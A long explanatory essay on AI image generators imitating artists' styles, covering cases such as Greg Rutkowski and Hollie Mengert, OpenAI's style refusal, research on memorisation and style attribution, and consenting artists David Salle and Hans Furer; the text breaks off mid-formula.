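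When Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022, putting Greg Rutkowski's name in a prompt no longer produced images in his style. One disappointed user asked "What did you do to Greg," according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Generator Stable Diffusion Releases Controversial New Version* (2022). Some users thought the company had removed his pictures from the training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, denied this and said artists' names had lost their effect because the new version encoded text differently, according to Fortune (2022). The developer Simon Willison explains in *Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the Importance of Negative Prompts for Good Results* that Stability AI had replaced OpenAI's text encoder, CLIP, with OpenCLIP. The old encoder had evidently associated Rutkowski's name with a certain kind of picture much more strongly than the new one did.

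Rutkowski had joined other artists in asking Stability AI to remove their work from its models. If Mostaque was right, the company had not removed Rutkowski's work but had unintentionally given him part of what he wanted, because people could no longer call it up by typing his name.

The relief was brief, because in 2023 a user trained a LoRA on Rutkowski's work and put it on Civitai. Harrison Dupré calls this "terrible behavior" in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*. Before the LoRA, there was arguably no virtual twin of Rutkowski, only a general model that responded to his name. The Center for Art Law notes that he joined the lawsuit *Andersen v. Stability AI* as a plaintiff in November 2023.

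Su and colleagues found that in two later models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, an artist's name also often had little or no effect on the style, even in a simple prompt. They suspect that the developers filtered the training data. This protects artists from casual imitation, but someone willing to spend an evening fine-tuning a model can still imitate an artist's style.

### Hollie Mengert

Mengert was much less famous than Rutkowski, and Stable Diffusion could not have imitated her from her name. In autumn 2022 a Reddit user called MysteryInc152 wrote that he had made a DreamBooth model inspired by her work because Stable Diffusion had few flat, two-dimensional illustration styles. He had trained it on 32 of her illustrations and released it under an open licence. People used it by putting "holliemengert artstyle" in the prompt. The most popular reply to his post asked how he thought she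 felt now that thousands of people could copy her style almost exactly.

Baio interviewed both Mengert and the model's maker, Ogbogu Kalu, a Nigerian mechanical engineering student living in Canada. Kalu wanted to make comic books but couldn't draw them himself. He had not previously known Mengert's work. Another Reddit user was struggling to train a model on it, and Kalu helped by improving the selection of pictures. The training took about two and a half hours on a rented graphics processor and cost less than two dollars.

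Mengert told Baio that the model felt invasive and that she would have refused if anyone had asked her. She added that she could not have agreed anyway, because some of the 32 pictures were jobs for clients such as Disney and Penguin Random House, who owned them. She had posted those only with the clients' permission. To get proper consent, the model's maker would have had to ask her and at least two large companies. In a copyright suit over those pictures, the companies, rather than Mengert, would hold the claim.

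Mengert also thought the model imitated her poorly. It had caught brush textures, colours and some shapes, which she called "the most surface-level area of art". She took pride in expression and likeable characters, and saw none of the decisions she would have made about them. Reporters had made much the same complaint about GANksy's pictures. But other people on Reddit thought the copies nearly exact, and an art director on a deadline may agree with them. An artist can best judge what makes her work her own, but perhaps not what her clients would accept.

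Kalu argued on Reddit that nobody who used Stable Diffusion could object to what he had done. He wrote that everyone who used it was helping to destroy the existing industry, and that those who objected only to models of a single artist were deceiving themselves, since there was "no functional difference". This is nearly true for Rutkowski, because a general model that responds to his name affects him in much the same way as one trained specifically on his pictures. It is false for Mengert, whose relative obscurity had protected her. Nobody could get her style from Stable Diffusion until Kalu trained his model, for less than two dollars, after which anybody could.

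He was less sure on the phone. He still expected courts to find the training lawful as fair use, the American defence for some unlicensed copying, and he pointed out that a 4-gigabyte model cannot contain the more than 100 terabytes of pictures used to train it. It can still contain a few of them, which experiments on memorisation examine. But when Baio asked whether an artist should have any say, he paused, then admitted that this case was different because it "directly uses the work of the artists themselves to replace them".

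The use of her name bothered Mengert most. If people had made something strange with a nameless illustration tool, she said, she would have had some distance from it. Kalu had thought about this beforehand and kept her name because he didn't want to train on one artist and hide her influence. The day after the interview, Baio told him how she felt. Within minutes Kalu renamed the model Illustration-Diffusion and added a line saying she was not affiliated with it. Two days later he published another model, trained on 40 pictures by the comic book artist James Daly III.

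The model's maker had decent reasons both for using Hollie Mengert's name and for dropping it. Using her name exploited her reputation, but dropping it meant that people would use her work without knowing whose it was. Only her permission would have solved both problems, and she would not have given it.

### Search results, wrong credits and bad company

Rutkowski and Mengert both objected to what happens to an artist's name, which is a separate issue from lost income. People post generated pictures together with their prompts, and search engines treat the words beside a picture as a description of it. A picture whose prompt ends in "by Greg Rutkowski" therefore appears to be credited to him, although the user typed his name only as an instruction. Within months, Rutkowski was saying that a search for his name brought up more AI work than his own, according to PetaPixel. *What is in a Text-to-Image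 Prompt* describes the same effect for popular artists in general. Neither source gives a count, but Kelly McKernan's experience with Google in 2023 suggests that Rutkowski was not exaggerating much.

On 17 September 2022, Janelle Shane edited her 2021 post on AI Weirdness, putting asterisks into Gurney's name where it introduced the generated landscape. She explained that she didn't want the post to compete with search results for his actual work. She left the name unaltered further down, where she writes about Gurney himself. The distinction is sensible, since only the first use could be mistaken for a credit. The edit was quick and voluntary, and it covered only one post.

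Wrongly crediting an artist with an AI imitation harms the artist in different ways depending on how good the imitation is. Rutkowski told the BBC that people discovering his work would be confused about what was his, and he reportedly had trouble telling some of the imitations from his own paintings. Mengert worried instead that people would see weak imitations and think less of her.

A model of an illustrator's style will draw whatever its users ask for, including subjects she would turn down in a commission. The cartoonist Sarah Andersen, the first-named plaintiff in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, wrote about this in her New York Times essay *The Alt-Right Manipulated My Comic. Then A.I. Claimed It* (2022). Far-right internet users had altered her comics to carry their own messages well before image generators were common. They had to change her existing comics by hand, but with a model of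 her style they could have new ones in any quantity.

Wagner and Cetinic found that on Civitai, where people share these models, the proportion of images rated not safe for work rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% at the end of December 2024. This category seems to include everything above the site's mildest rating, so it is much broader than pornography, and the figure does not show how many of the images used an artist's style. Still, an illustrator of children's books who finds her name on a model there has reason to wonder what people are making with it.

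### OpenAI and the styles of living artists

OpenAI has had a rule against imitating living artists' styles since 2023, when it built its image generator DALL·E 3 to decline such requests, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend*. In March 2025 the company put a new generator into ChatGPT. It is autoregressive rather than a diffusion model, which means that it builds up a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. It too could imitate artists by name. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the safety document for the release, mentions concern among artists and says that the company took a "conservative approach" by adding a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist. It gives test results for refusals of erotic and violent images, but not for refusals of living artists' styles.

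Within two days, users had filled social media with family photographs redrawn as stills from Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company behind *Spirited Away* and *My Neighbor Totoro*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, changed his own profile picture to match. When reporters asked how this fitted with the new refusal, the company said it still blocked the styles of individual living artists but permitted "broader studio styles", according to Fortune (2025) and an AFP report carried by SpaceDaily. eWeek reported in its headline that OpenAI had stopped the trend, which contradicts that statement. ChatGPT's own behaviour may have caused the confusion. In tests for The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, it drew some Ghibli pictures and answered other requests with a copyright warning, apparently without any policy behind the difference.

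The distinction between individual and studio styles has some merit. Many people create a studio's style, so no single animator loses an identity when strangers borrow it. A studio also has lawyers, which Mengert did not. But Ghibli is a poor example of an impersonal studio. Hayao Miyazaki co-founded it, directed its best-known films and was alive, aged 84, when the craze began. Most people who admire the Ghibli look would call it his. The illustrator Jayd Ait-Kaci called the trend "especially insidious and malicious" because Miyazaki had been so scathing about AI.

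People circulated a 2016 clip in which Hayao Miyazaki says he is "utterly disgusted" by an AI demonstration. He was talking about a particular piece of computer animation, years before anyone could generate a family portrait in his style, so the clip is weak evidence of his opinion of the portraits. He had not commented on them directly by mid-April 2025, according to the European Commission's *Studio Ghibli vs AI* (2025). He might well have hated them, but OpenAI's rule did not depend on his opinion.

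The refusal gives living artists some protection for their style, which copyright mostly does not, but it is only a company policy that OpenAI can change. It is unclear whether it still applies in late 2026. The safety documents for two newer versions, OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 in April and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) in September, do not mention artists' styles. Both describe safeguards that build on the previous version's, so the refusal may well have survived, but an artist could not confirm this from either document.

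### Picture libraries and model-sharing sites

Adobe has a stricter rule for people who submit AI-generated pictures to its stock library. Its *Content policy for artist names, known people, fictional characters*, last updated in June 2026, bars artists' names and phrases such as "in the style of" from prompts, titles and keywords. The ban on names in titles and keywords directly addresses the problem that Rutkowski described, because search engines index those words. Adobe can easily check titles and keywords, but not the prompt, which contributors need not reveal. Three of the six researchers on Su and Shechtman's paper work at Adobe. The team built a collection of 1.95 million generated images to test whether software can tell from a picture which artist its prompt named. The software had the most trouble with prompts that mixed several artists.

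Model-sharing sites are harder to moderate than sites that host only pictures, because they also host the means of making them. As Robert Gorwa and Michael Veale explain in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023), a site usually can't see what a model was trained on, and even if it could, there is no general answer to whether imitating an artist's style breaks the law. Moderators can judge a model by its declared purpose, by what people have done with it, or by what they are likely to do with it. The declared purpose is by far the easiest to check, since it is often in the title. By that test, the same file is an obvious case for review under the name hollie-mengert-artstyle but not under the name Illustration-Diffusion.

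In May 2025 Civitai banned models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people, under pressure from payment companies and new laws, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. A ban on likeness covers a model that draws Mengert's face but not one that imitates her style. Wagner and Cetinic, summarising Gorwa and Veale's research, list weak responses to artists' concerns about consent among the failures of such sites, and the ban did little to correct this failure.

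Even a rule on style would apply only to copies on the site that adopted it. By July 2025 users had moved more than 5,000 of the banned likeness models to Hugging Face, a much larger general site for AI models, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Round could delete GANksy because he had the only copy, but Kalu published his model under an open licence, and anyone who downloaded it before he removed Mengert's name could keep using it under that name.

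## Experiments that separate style from copied pictures

An image model is far too small to store all its training pictures, but researchers have made Stable Diffusion reproduce some of them almost exactly. They find these copies by comparing generated pictures with the training set. Other researchers test whether people or software attribute a generated picture to a particular artist, whether or not it copies anything. The same picture can get opposite results on the two tests, and the maker of a virtual twin hopes for pictures that are attributed to the artist but don't copy the artist's existing work.

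### Searching for copies

The strictest way to look for a copy is to compare pixels. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, measured the distance between two pictures *a* and *b* like this:

$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i}(a_i - b_i)^2}$$

Each picture is a list of *d* colour values between 0 and 1. If every value differs by 0.1, the distance is 0.1. The researchers counted a generated picture as a copy if it was within 0.15 of a training picture. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02. (Other researchers usually cite this paper as Carlini et al., after Nicholas Carlini, who contributed equally.)

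The researchers took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated pictures in Stable Diffusion's training set and generated 500 pictures from each, or 175 million. Different starting noise normally gives different pictures, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, the model had probably memorised a training picture. They found 94 copies within the 0.15 limit, and 109 when they included near-copies they had recognised by eye. That is about one caption in 3,200, even though they had chosen the captions most likely to produce copies.

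Few of the copies were art. Photographs of people made up 58%, products for sale 17%, and logos and posters 14%. About a dozen pictures were something else. An illustrator could find this fairly reassuring, at least about the general model.

Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, used a looser definition of copying, under which a single copied object is enough. Their software turns each picture into a list of numbers called a descriptor, designed so that a picture and an altered copy of it get similar lists. Identical pictures have a similarity score of 1, and the researchers looked for copying above 0.5. Of the pictures they generated from 9,000 random training captions, about 170, or 1.88%, scored above 0.5. This is probably an undercount, because they searched only 12 million of the more than 2 billion training pictures.

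None of the generated pictures matched the one whose caption was used as the prompt, but some copied other pictures. Adding the words "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced the same sofa about 20% of the time.

A single score for a whole picture can miss a copied part. Suppose that a generated picture copies a tree from the corner of a painting, and that its four regions score 0.95, 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10 against the same regions of the painting. The average of 0.30 would hide the copying, but the maximum of 0.95 would show it. Somepalli's team therefore also tried a score that compares the descriptors piece by piece and keeps the highest result.

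Training captions make copying more likely than ordinary prompts do. *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, by the same team (Somepalli, Singla and colleagues, 2023), tested 100,000 prompts from real users on Stable Diffusion 2.1. About 1,200 pictures, or 1.2%, scored above 0.5. Some were false alarms caused by plain textures, but the search covered only about 40% of the training data, so it must also have missed copies. One user had asked for a flower made of fire "by artgerm", the name of an illustrator. The result closely matched a picture of orchids credited to someone else, Jessica Jenney, and the user could not have known that from the prompt.

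### What makes copying likelier

Duplicates in the training set are the best-known cause of copying. Most of the pictures that Nasr and colleagues extracted appeared there at least 100 times, although their choice of captions favoured duplicates. In the 2022 study by Somepalli and colleagues, the training pictures that generated images matched most closely appeared 34.1 times on average, compared with 11.6 for a random training picture.

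Captions also affect how much a model copies. In 2023 Somepalli and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion several times on the same pictures, with different captions each time. The model copied least when every caption was "An image" and most when each caption described its own picture. They compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one item from memory. Giving a duplicated picture several different captions reduced copying.

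Larger models and longer training also seem to increase copying. Imagen, a Google model with more than twice as many parameters as Stable Diffusion, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated pictures that Nasr's team tried. It also reproduced three of 500 unusual pictures that appeared only once in its training set. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of 10,000 such pictures.

The size of the training set matters most for virtual twins. Somepalli's team trained small diffusion models on photographs of faces. With 300 photographs, the model mostly produced copies, and with 3,000 it still produced some. With the full set of about 30,000, the researchers found close resemblances but no exact copies. A twin's training set is usually smaller than any of these, but its maker starts from a model already trained on many other pictures.

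The add-ons in *Opt-In Art* were trained for 1,000 steps with five pictures per step, on an average of about 22 paintings per artist, which works out to about 230 times per painting. The researchers still report that the add-ons produced new pictures rather than copies. This was partly because they restricted each add-on to the later layers of the network, which reduced overfitting.

Whether a twin imitates a style or copies pictures may depend partly on when its maker stops training it. In *Synthetic images aid the recognition of human-made art forgeries*, Ostmeyer, Schaerf and colleagues (2023) trained a GAN on portraits by many painters and then continued on one painter at a time, including Van Gogh. When they trained for too long, the model stopped varying its pictures and produced almost exact reproductions of the training set. The same can happen to diffusion models. *The Physics of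 Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1 for 262,144 steps instead of 8,192 doubled the similarity between its output and its training pictures.

Sharing a twin can expose the pictures it was trained on. *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a method for recovering training pictures from fine-tuned models shared online.

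### Newer models

Stability AI removed duplicates from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.1. This version almost stopped reproducing the heavily duplicated pictures that Somepalli and colleagues had identified in the training data. But the 1.2% figure also comes from this version, so removing duplicates did not stop all copying.

More recent papers agree that exact copying has declined. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) describes it as "much rarer" in newer models trained without duplicates. The researchers test Stable Diffusion 2.0 only for template memorisation, in which a model keeps the layout of a training picture and varies the details. But their evidence for the decline is a 2023 study, and the models they test date from 2022.

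Much of the recent work uses these old models because their training data is public. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) points out that the early searches relied on aids such as known captions, access to the training set or filtering on a huge scale. Companies rarely publish the training data of commercial generators, so outsiders can't repeat these searches on them, and any copying rate for the leading image generators of late 2026 would be a guess.

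### ArtSavant and the 372 artists

In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) first looked for copies. They prompted Stable Diffusion 2 with the titles of 1,500 works by Van Gogh, each followed by his name, and compared each result with the painting of that title. The great majority had similarity scores below 0.75, far from a duplicate on their scale. But Van Gogh's choppy brushwork and bright, unblended colours kept appearing, even in images with very low scores.

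ArtSavant looks for an artist's style by comparing sets of pictures. Its developers concluded that comparing pairs is the wrong approach, since style consists of whatever recurs across an artist's work. The tool's reference collection holds about 91,000 paintings from WikiArt by 372 artists, with at least 100 works each.

DeepMatch, the first part of the tool, is a classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, here the 372 artists. It uses descriptors from CLIP, a network trained on captioned pictures. The researchers trained it on 80% of the collection and tested it on the rest. It named the right artist for 72.8% of individual paintings, compared with about 0.3% for random guessing. DeepMatch attributes a whole set of pictures to an artist if it assigns at least half of them to that artist. By this rule, it recognised 89.3% of the artists from real paintings not used in training.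 Understandably, it could not reliably separate the American painter Jamie Wyeth from his father, Andrew.

DeepMatch doesn't show the reasons for its answers, which would be a drawback in court. The second part, TagMatch, describes each picture with tags from a vocabulary of 260 terms for features such as colour, medium, brushwork and subject. A single tag, such as simple colours, fits many painters, so TagMatch looks for combinations that recur in one artist's work and are rare elsewhere. For Canaletto, one such combination is repetitive composition, buildings and dark brown. TagMatch is less accurate than DeepMatch, naming the right artist first for 61.6% of artists, but a user can see which tags and pictures led to the answer.

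The tags are imprecise. In a check with three human judges per picture, most of the judges rejected the tag in 17% of cases, and all three agreed in only 51%. TagMatch treats the combination of landscape, simple colours and impressionistic style as unique to Gustave Loiseau among the 372 artists. Monet is also in the collection, so the result probably reflects how sparingly the software assigns tags more than anything distinctive about Loiseau.

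Moayeri's team then generated a version of every painting in the collection with three models: Stable Diffusion 1.4, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and OpenJourney. On average, DeepMatch identified the intended artist for 20.2% of the 372 artists, or about 75. TagMatch ranked the right artist first for only 12.95%. For 16 artists, DeepMatch attributed at least 75% of the generated pictures correctly. The artists the paper names from this group are mostly well-known painters such as Van Gogh, Monet and Renoir, but they also include two living artists, Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka.

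A result like this should relieve most artists, as the researchers suggest, but only about people who type an artist's name into a general model. The researchers did no fine-tuning, which they acknowledge would be "a much more threatening scenario". Hollie Mengert would probably have passed this test comfortably before Kalu trained his model.

### Other measures, and human judges

An earlier experiment, *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (2023), reports success for 63 of 70 artists, which seems to contradict the 20% figure, but its test was much easier. An imitation counted as successful if the artist's real work was significantly closer to Stable Diffusion's imitations of that artist than to its imitations of the others. Weak imitations can pass that test even if most of the pictures would not be matched to the right artist over 371 others.

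Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, tried to build a descriptor for style alone, called CSD. They trained it on about 512,000 pictures labelled with artists, movements and media, so that pictures sharing a label would get similar descriptors. They also trained it to ignore flips and rotations but not changes in colour or sharpness, which are part of style. CSD can score how similar a generated picture is to the average descriptor of an artist's paintings.

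Researchers tested 96 artists on Stable Diffusion 2.1, and Greg Rutkowski scored low, although version 1.4 had captured his style. They attribute the low score to the removal of his work from the training data. Stability AI's founder had denied that the work was removed, and the score cannot establish whether it was.

CSD also has trouble telling apart painters with similar styles. In a collection of work by 1,119 artists, the closest match it found for a painting was by the same artist 64.56% of the time, and it regularly confused Monet, Alfred Sisley and Loiseau. People without special training do worse. When 30 of them had to pick which of four pictures was by the same artist as a fifth, they were less accurate than all but one of the programs tested.

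People are also bad at the separate task of telling whether a human made a picture. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) cites several studies in which viewers performed at or near chance when distinguishing AI-made paintings from human ones.

Many people would now ask a chatbot who painted something. In *Artificial Intelligence and Misinformation in Art*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) tested six fairly small models that can interpret pictures. They showed the models nearly 40,000 real paintings by 128 artists, along with AI imitations, and asked whether each was a real painting by a named artist. OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini rejected over 95% of the imitations made with Stable Diffusion 3.5, but it also rejected many genuine paintings. Mistral's Pixtral tended to accept whatever name it was given, though like the other five models it did not accept the *Mona Lisa* as a Leonardo.

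The six models accepted Stable Diffusion's imitations more often under the imitated artist's name than under a random one, so Stable Diffusion had reproduced some of the artist's style. The models seldom accepted imitations from two other generators, Flux and F-Lite, under either name.

### A model that had never seen a painting

In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimated how many training pictures a general model needs to imitate an artist's style or a person's face. Training a series of models with different numbers of Van Goghs would have cost millions of dollars, so they took hundreds of artists and celebrities who appear in the training data at very different rates, generated 1,000 pictures for each, and looked for the point at which the likeness improves sharply. That point came at between 200 and 600 training pictures, depending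 on the model and on whether the subject was a face or a style. The method assumes that one artist is about as easy to learn as another, which is doubtful, but the result helps explain why typing an artist's name works for famous painters and not for most illustrators.

Fine-tuning needs far fewer pictures, but the base model has usually been trained on an enormous amount of art already. *Opt-In Art* estimates that Stable Diffusion 1.4's training set contained more than 191 million pictures of artworks. It examines whether a model could learn a style without that earlier training on art.

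Researchers trained a model on about 9 million photographs, after using captions and software to filter out art. In a sample of 10,000 of the remaining photographs, about 70 still showed art, mostly sculptures and logos, but none showed a painting. The researchers also replaced the usual text encoder, which had learned from pictures, with one trained only on text. As a check, they searched for a prompt that would make the model paint like Van Gogh and did not find one.

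Then they trained a LoRA for each of 17 artists on between 9 and 50 paintings. Training reduces the sum of two errors:

$$\lVert \epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t,t,c^*) - \epsilon \rVert^2 + w\,\lVert \epsilon_{\text{new}}(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_{\text{old}}(x_t,t,c) \rVert^2$$

Here *x<sub>t</sub>* is a painting with noise *ε* added, *c* is a plain description of what it shows, and *c\** is that description followed by "in the style of" and an invented word. Reducing the first error, the usual one for a diffusion model, teaches the add-on to paint like the artist when the phrase is present. The second error compares the model with and without the add-on when the phrase is absent, and reducing it keeps the model from changing how it generally draws rivers and people. Reducing the two errors together ties the style to the phrase and not to the subject. The researchers set *w* to 50. With *w* at 0, the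 average CSD style score fell from 0.29 to 0.14.

In the human test, 42 people looked at three real works by an artist and chose which of two generated pictures fitted the style better. They preferred the photograph-trained model with its add-on to Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name in 76.2% of cases. The photograph-trained model did about as well as Stable Diffusion with the same kind of add-on. But it won only 31.5% of comparisons with Stable Diffusion using StyleAligned, another style-transfer method, so training on a lot of art evidently still helps with some methods.

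The researchers also made a model of the painter Alan Kenny, with his consent, from 11 of his works. He thought the compositions in the model's pictures were weak but recognised his gradations of landscape and shape. He said that if someone posted the pictures online, people would text him to say they had seen his work. He found this "terrifying and a bit exciting at the same time".

An artist can therefore be imitated without collecting art on a massive scale. Prompting with an artist's name does require such a collection, but a fine-tuned twin needs mass collection only to learn what things look like in general, and photographs can supply that. The 9 to 50 paintings then make the result look like a Matisse. Abrahamsen and Yao (2023), in *Inventing art styles with no artistic training data*, had already produced painterly pictures with models trained only on photographs, but in invented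 styles rather than those of real artists.

This puts much more weight on permission for those few works. If an artist's style came from millions of pictures, her own refusal would change very little, and a developer could plausibly say that asking everyone was impossible. Neither is true of a twin. The maker picked perhaps 22 pictures, knows whose they are, and could write to the owners in an afternoon. (The people who took the 9 million photographs have their own question of consent, but it isn't about their style.)

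### One picture, two scores and a court

A generated picture from the Van Gogh experiment might score 0.4 against the painting named in its prompt and be attributed to Van Gogh by DeepMatch. This score is invented, but it would be unremarkable among the 1,500 pictures.

The low score does not rule out copying from other pictures, because Moayeri's team compared each picture only with the painting in its prompt. Somepalli and colleagues found in 2022 that copies tended to come from some other picture. A proper search would cover all of Van Gogh's work, comparing parts of paintings as well as whole ones. Even if nothing scored above 0.5, that would show only that the method found no copy at that threshold, and another threshold might give a different result. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) uses 0.7 with the same kind of descriptor, and Somepalli's team calls the level of similarity that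 counts as replication "subjective". Strict thresholds can also mislead. When Nasr and colleagues tried a pixel distance of 0.05 on very small pictures, nearly all the matches were blue sky or green landscape.

DeepMatch's answer shows that, in CLIP's representation, the picture is closer to Van Gogh's work than to that of the other 371 artists. The work of a Van Gogh follower who isn't in the collection might be closer still. The classifier may also be responding to the picture's subject. When Somepalli and colleagues used CLIP in 2024 to find matches for a generated picture of a dog, it tended to return pictures of other dogs. ArtSavant's prompts contain the titles of real paintings, so the generated Canalettos presumably often show Venice.

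Even CSD, which was meant to avoid this problem, did much worse with unusual subjects. When the prompt asked only for a painting in an artist's style, the closest match in a large collection carried that artist's name 24.5% of the time. When the prompt asked for a dog in the artist's style, this fell to 4.9%. The image model may imitate painters badly when it has to draw a dog, or CSD may need a familiar subject to recognise them. Subject is partly a matter of style, so there may be no clean way to separate the two.

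Van Gogh's copyrights expired long ago, but a living painter whose work produced the same two scores could sue in the United States. The court would first ask which of her paintings the picture is supposed to copy. It would then decide what the two have in common, how much of that is protected expression rather than style, and whether the similarity is substantial. It could not answer any of these questions from the two scores. Whether the model's maker was entitled to copy her paintings for training is a separate question, and would remain open even if the model never reproduced one.

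Moayeri and colleagues, who include a law professor, designed ArtSavant with the American copyright test in mind. TagMatch corresponds to the part of the test that analyses individual elements, and DeepMatch to the part that considers the overall look and feel. But the researchers apply both methods to an artist's whole body of work, while acknowledging that copyright does not currently protect style. A DeepMatch result is good evidence of what the painter Hayuk called the "core" of her work, but that core was not enough to support her copyright claim against Starbucks.

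The result might be more useful in a claim that buyers were misled about who made the picture. But such a claim depends on what buyers would think, and the 30 people in Somepalli's test were worse than most of the software at recognising an artist's style.

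## Artists who had models made of their own work

Alan Kenny agreed to a model of his style for an experiment. The American painter David Salle had one built for his studio and based four exhibitions on it between 2024 and 2026. The Swiss painter Hans Furer let a computer scientist train models on five decades of his work and then copied some of the results onto canvas by hand. These artists all agreed to the models, unlike Hollie Mengert, who complained that nobody had asked her, so their cases make it easier to see whether anything else is wrong.

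### David Salle

Salle made his name in New York in the early 1980s with paintings that set unrelated images side by side. In 2021 he thought of a virtual game in which players would rearrange pieces of his pictures. The game came to nothing, but through it he met Danika Laszuk and Grant Davis, the creator of the AI sketching app Wand (Moffitt, *David Salle*, 2025).

Image generators did not impress Salle at first. In an interview with Delgado (2025), *David Salle's brush with artificial intelligence*, he says he typed in "a painting by David Salle" and got a portrait that looked partly like his work and partly like Francis Bacon's. So a general model could already imitate him a little before he had agreed to anything.

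Small (2023) watched three working sessions for the New York Times article *Is It Good Enough to Fool My Gallerist?* and reports that Davis fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on hundreds of Salle's paintings and then on dozens of detailed photographs of them. The prompts included lines by Salle's friend, the poet Ben Lerner, who had given permission. In one session the model produced about 50 pictures. Salle criticised them, drew on top of some and picked out the best as examples of what the model should make. The first results were poor, with blobby landscapes, flat abstractions and figures without brushstrokes. A line about looking up at the sky produced pictures like the covers of science fiction novels.

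Salle thought the problem was the edges. He told The Art Newspaper (2025) that an edge in a digital picture is only one pixel next to another, whereas a painter makes an edge with a stroke, and much of a painter's style lies in how that stroke is made. He first tried to teach the model much as he had been taught as a child, adding paintings by Edward Hopper for light and shadow, Giorgio de Chirico for extreme perspective and Arthur Dove for the use of black. (Moffitt's list also includes Andy Warhol, for colour.) Salle later decided that he hadn't really needed them. In late 2023, he got the results he wanted by using dozens of his own quick paintings of figures and household objects, done with a thick brush. After that, the edges in the model's pictures looked like brushstrokes and defined forms.

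He judged this by eye and did not compare the model with one trained without the sketches. But his explanation fits how fine-tuning works. The sketches had different subjects but shared the same heavy brushwork, so the brushwork was the main thing for the model to learn.

For *Some Versions of Pastoral*, which opened at the Thaddaeus Ropac gallery in London in April 2025, Salle trained the model on his *Pastorals*, a series from around 2000. Those paintings rework a nineteenth-century opera backdrop of a couple beside a lake as interlocking pieces in several clashing palettes. By then he was working without text prompts. Davis had built a lever that runs from "similar" to "dissimilar", and Salle moved it until the pictures differed from the *Pastorals* as much as he wanted.

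A diffusion model offers an easy way to get this effect, though Davis may have used another. Instead of starting from pure noise, the program starts from an existing picture, *x*<sub>0</sub>, mixed with noise, *ε*:

$$x_t = \sqrt{a}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a}\,\epsilon$$

With *a* at 0.9, the picture has a weight of about 0.95 and the noise about 0.32, so the composition remains and the model mostly repaints the details. With *a* at 0.1, the weights are reversed, and the model has to generate most of the composition again.

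Salle might save 500 of the resulting pictures, print them on paper and choose perhaps ten to print on canvas. He then painted over the prints in oil, acrylic, vinyl paint and charcoal, adding fragments of figures and everyday objects. He told Delgado that almost nothing of the digital image is left in some of the finished works.

Other people also stood to gain from the model. Laszuk ran a programme for the venture capital firm Betaworks that paired artists with engineers, and the firm might take a percentage of the profits. Davis was developing Wand as a product for artists generally, and Small calls Salle "something like a guinea pig" for it. Who owns the model is unclear. Right Click Save's *Working with a custom AI model sharpens the artist's critical take* (2026) describes it as Salle's proprietary model, but Salle told Delgado that the code was in Wand, which Davis invented. Perhaps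 Salle controls the trained model and Davis controls the software around it.

Critics have mostly been kind, partly because Salle paints so much of each picture himself. Jager (2024), in *The Painter of No Context*, called the first series "dazzling, inventive" and treated the printed backgrounds as only a start. Creative Bloq found a "chaotic randomness" in the London paintings that suggested both a lack of meaning and something new. It also thought they looked more hand-painted from a distance than the original *Pastorals*. Moffitt wondered whether AI could add anything to Salle's work or would only produce more of the same. In 2023, Small had described the unpainted output as "a pastiche of pastiches", which seems fair given how much Salle already borrowed.

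Delgado asked Salle whether concerns about training on artists' work without permission had come up during the project. Salle replied that he had looked at a lot of digital art and found none of it interesting because people approached it too generally, but he did not address the question of permission.

### Hans Furer

Bernhard Egger, a computer scientist at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, wanted to know whether an image model could make abstract art that people would find interesting. He first considered ArtBench, a collection of 60,000 pictures in ten styles, but its copyright position was unclear. Egger and Furer (2026), in *AI-Experiment*, give several practical reasons for using the work of one living artist, Furer, instead, and his consent was only one of them. His cooperation would remove the copyright worry, he was interested in the technology, and he could paint the results.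 He had also produced about one painting a month for 50 years, nearly all of them square since 1980, which suits an image model. Furer is also a lawyer, according to Aravidou, Klamt and Trubarova (2025), in *Ausstellungskatalog zum KI-Experiment*, so he was better placed than most artists to know what he was agreeing to.

High-quality photographs of the paintings already existed, many of them from a 2013 catalogue of his work. Egger divided them into five periods between 1971 and 2023, with 131 to 201 paintings in each. These counts add up to at least 655 paintings, although Egger and Furer also give the total as roughly 500. He used DreamBooth to train two models for each period, one from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and one from 2.1, for a total of ten.

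DreamBooth normally reduces the sum of two errors:

$$\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x'_t,t,c')-\epsilon' \rVert^2$$

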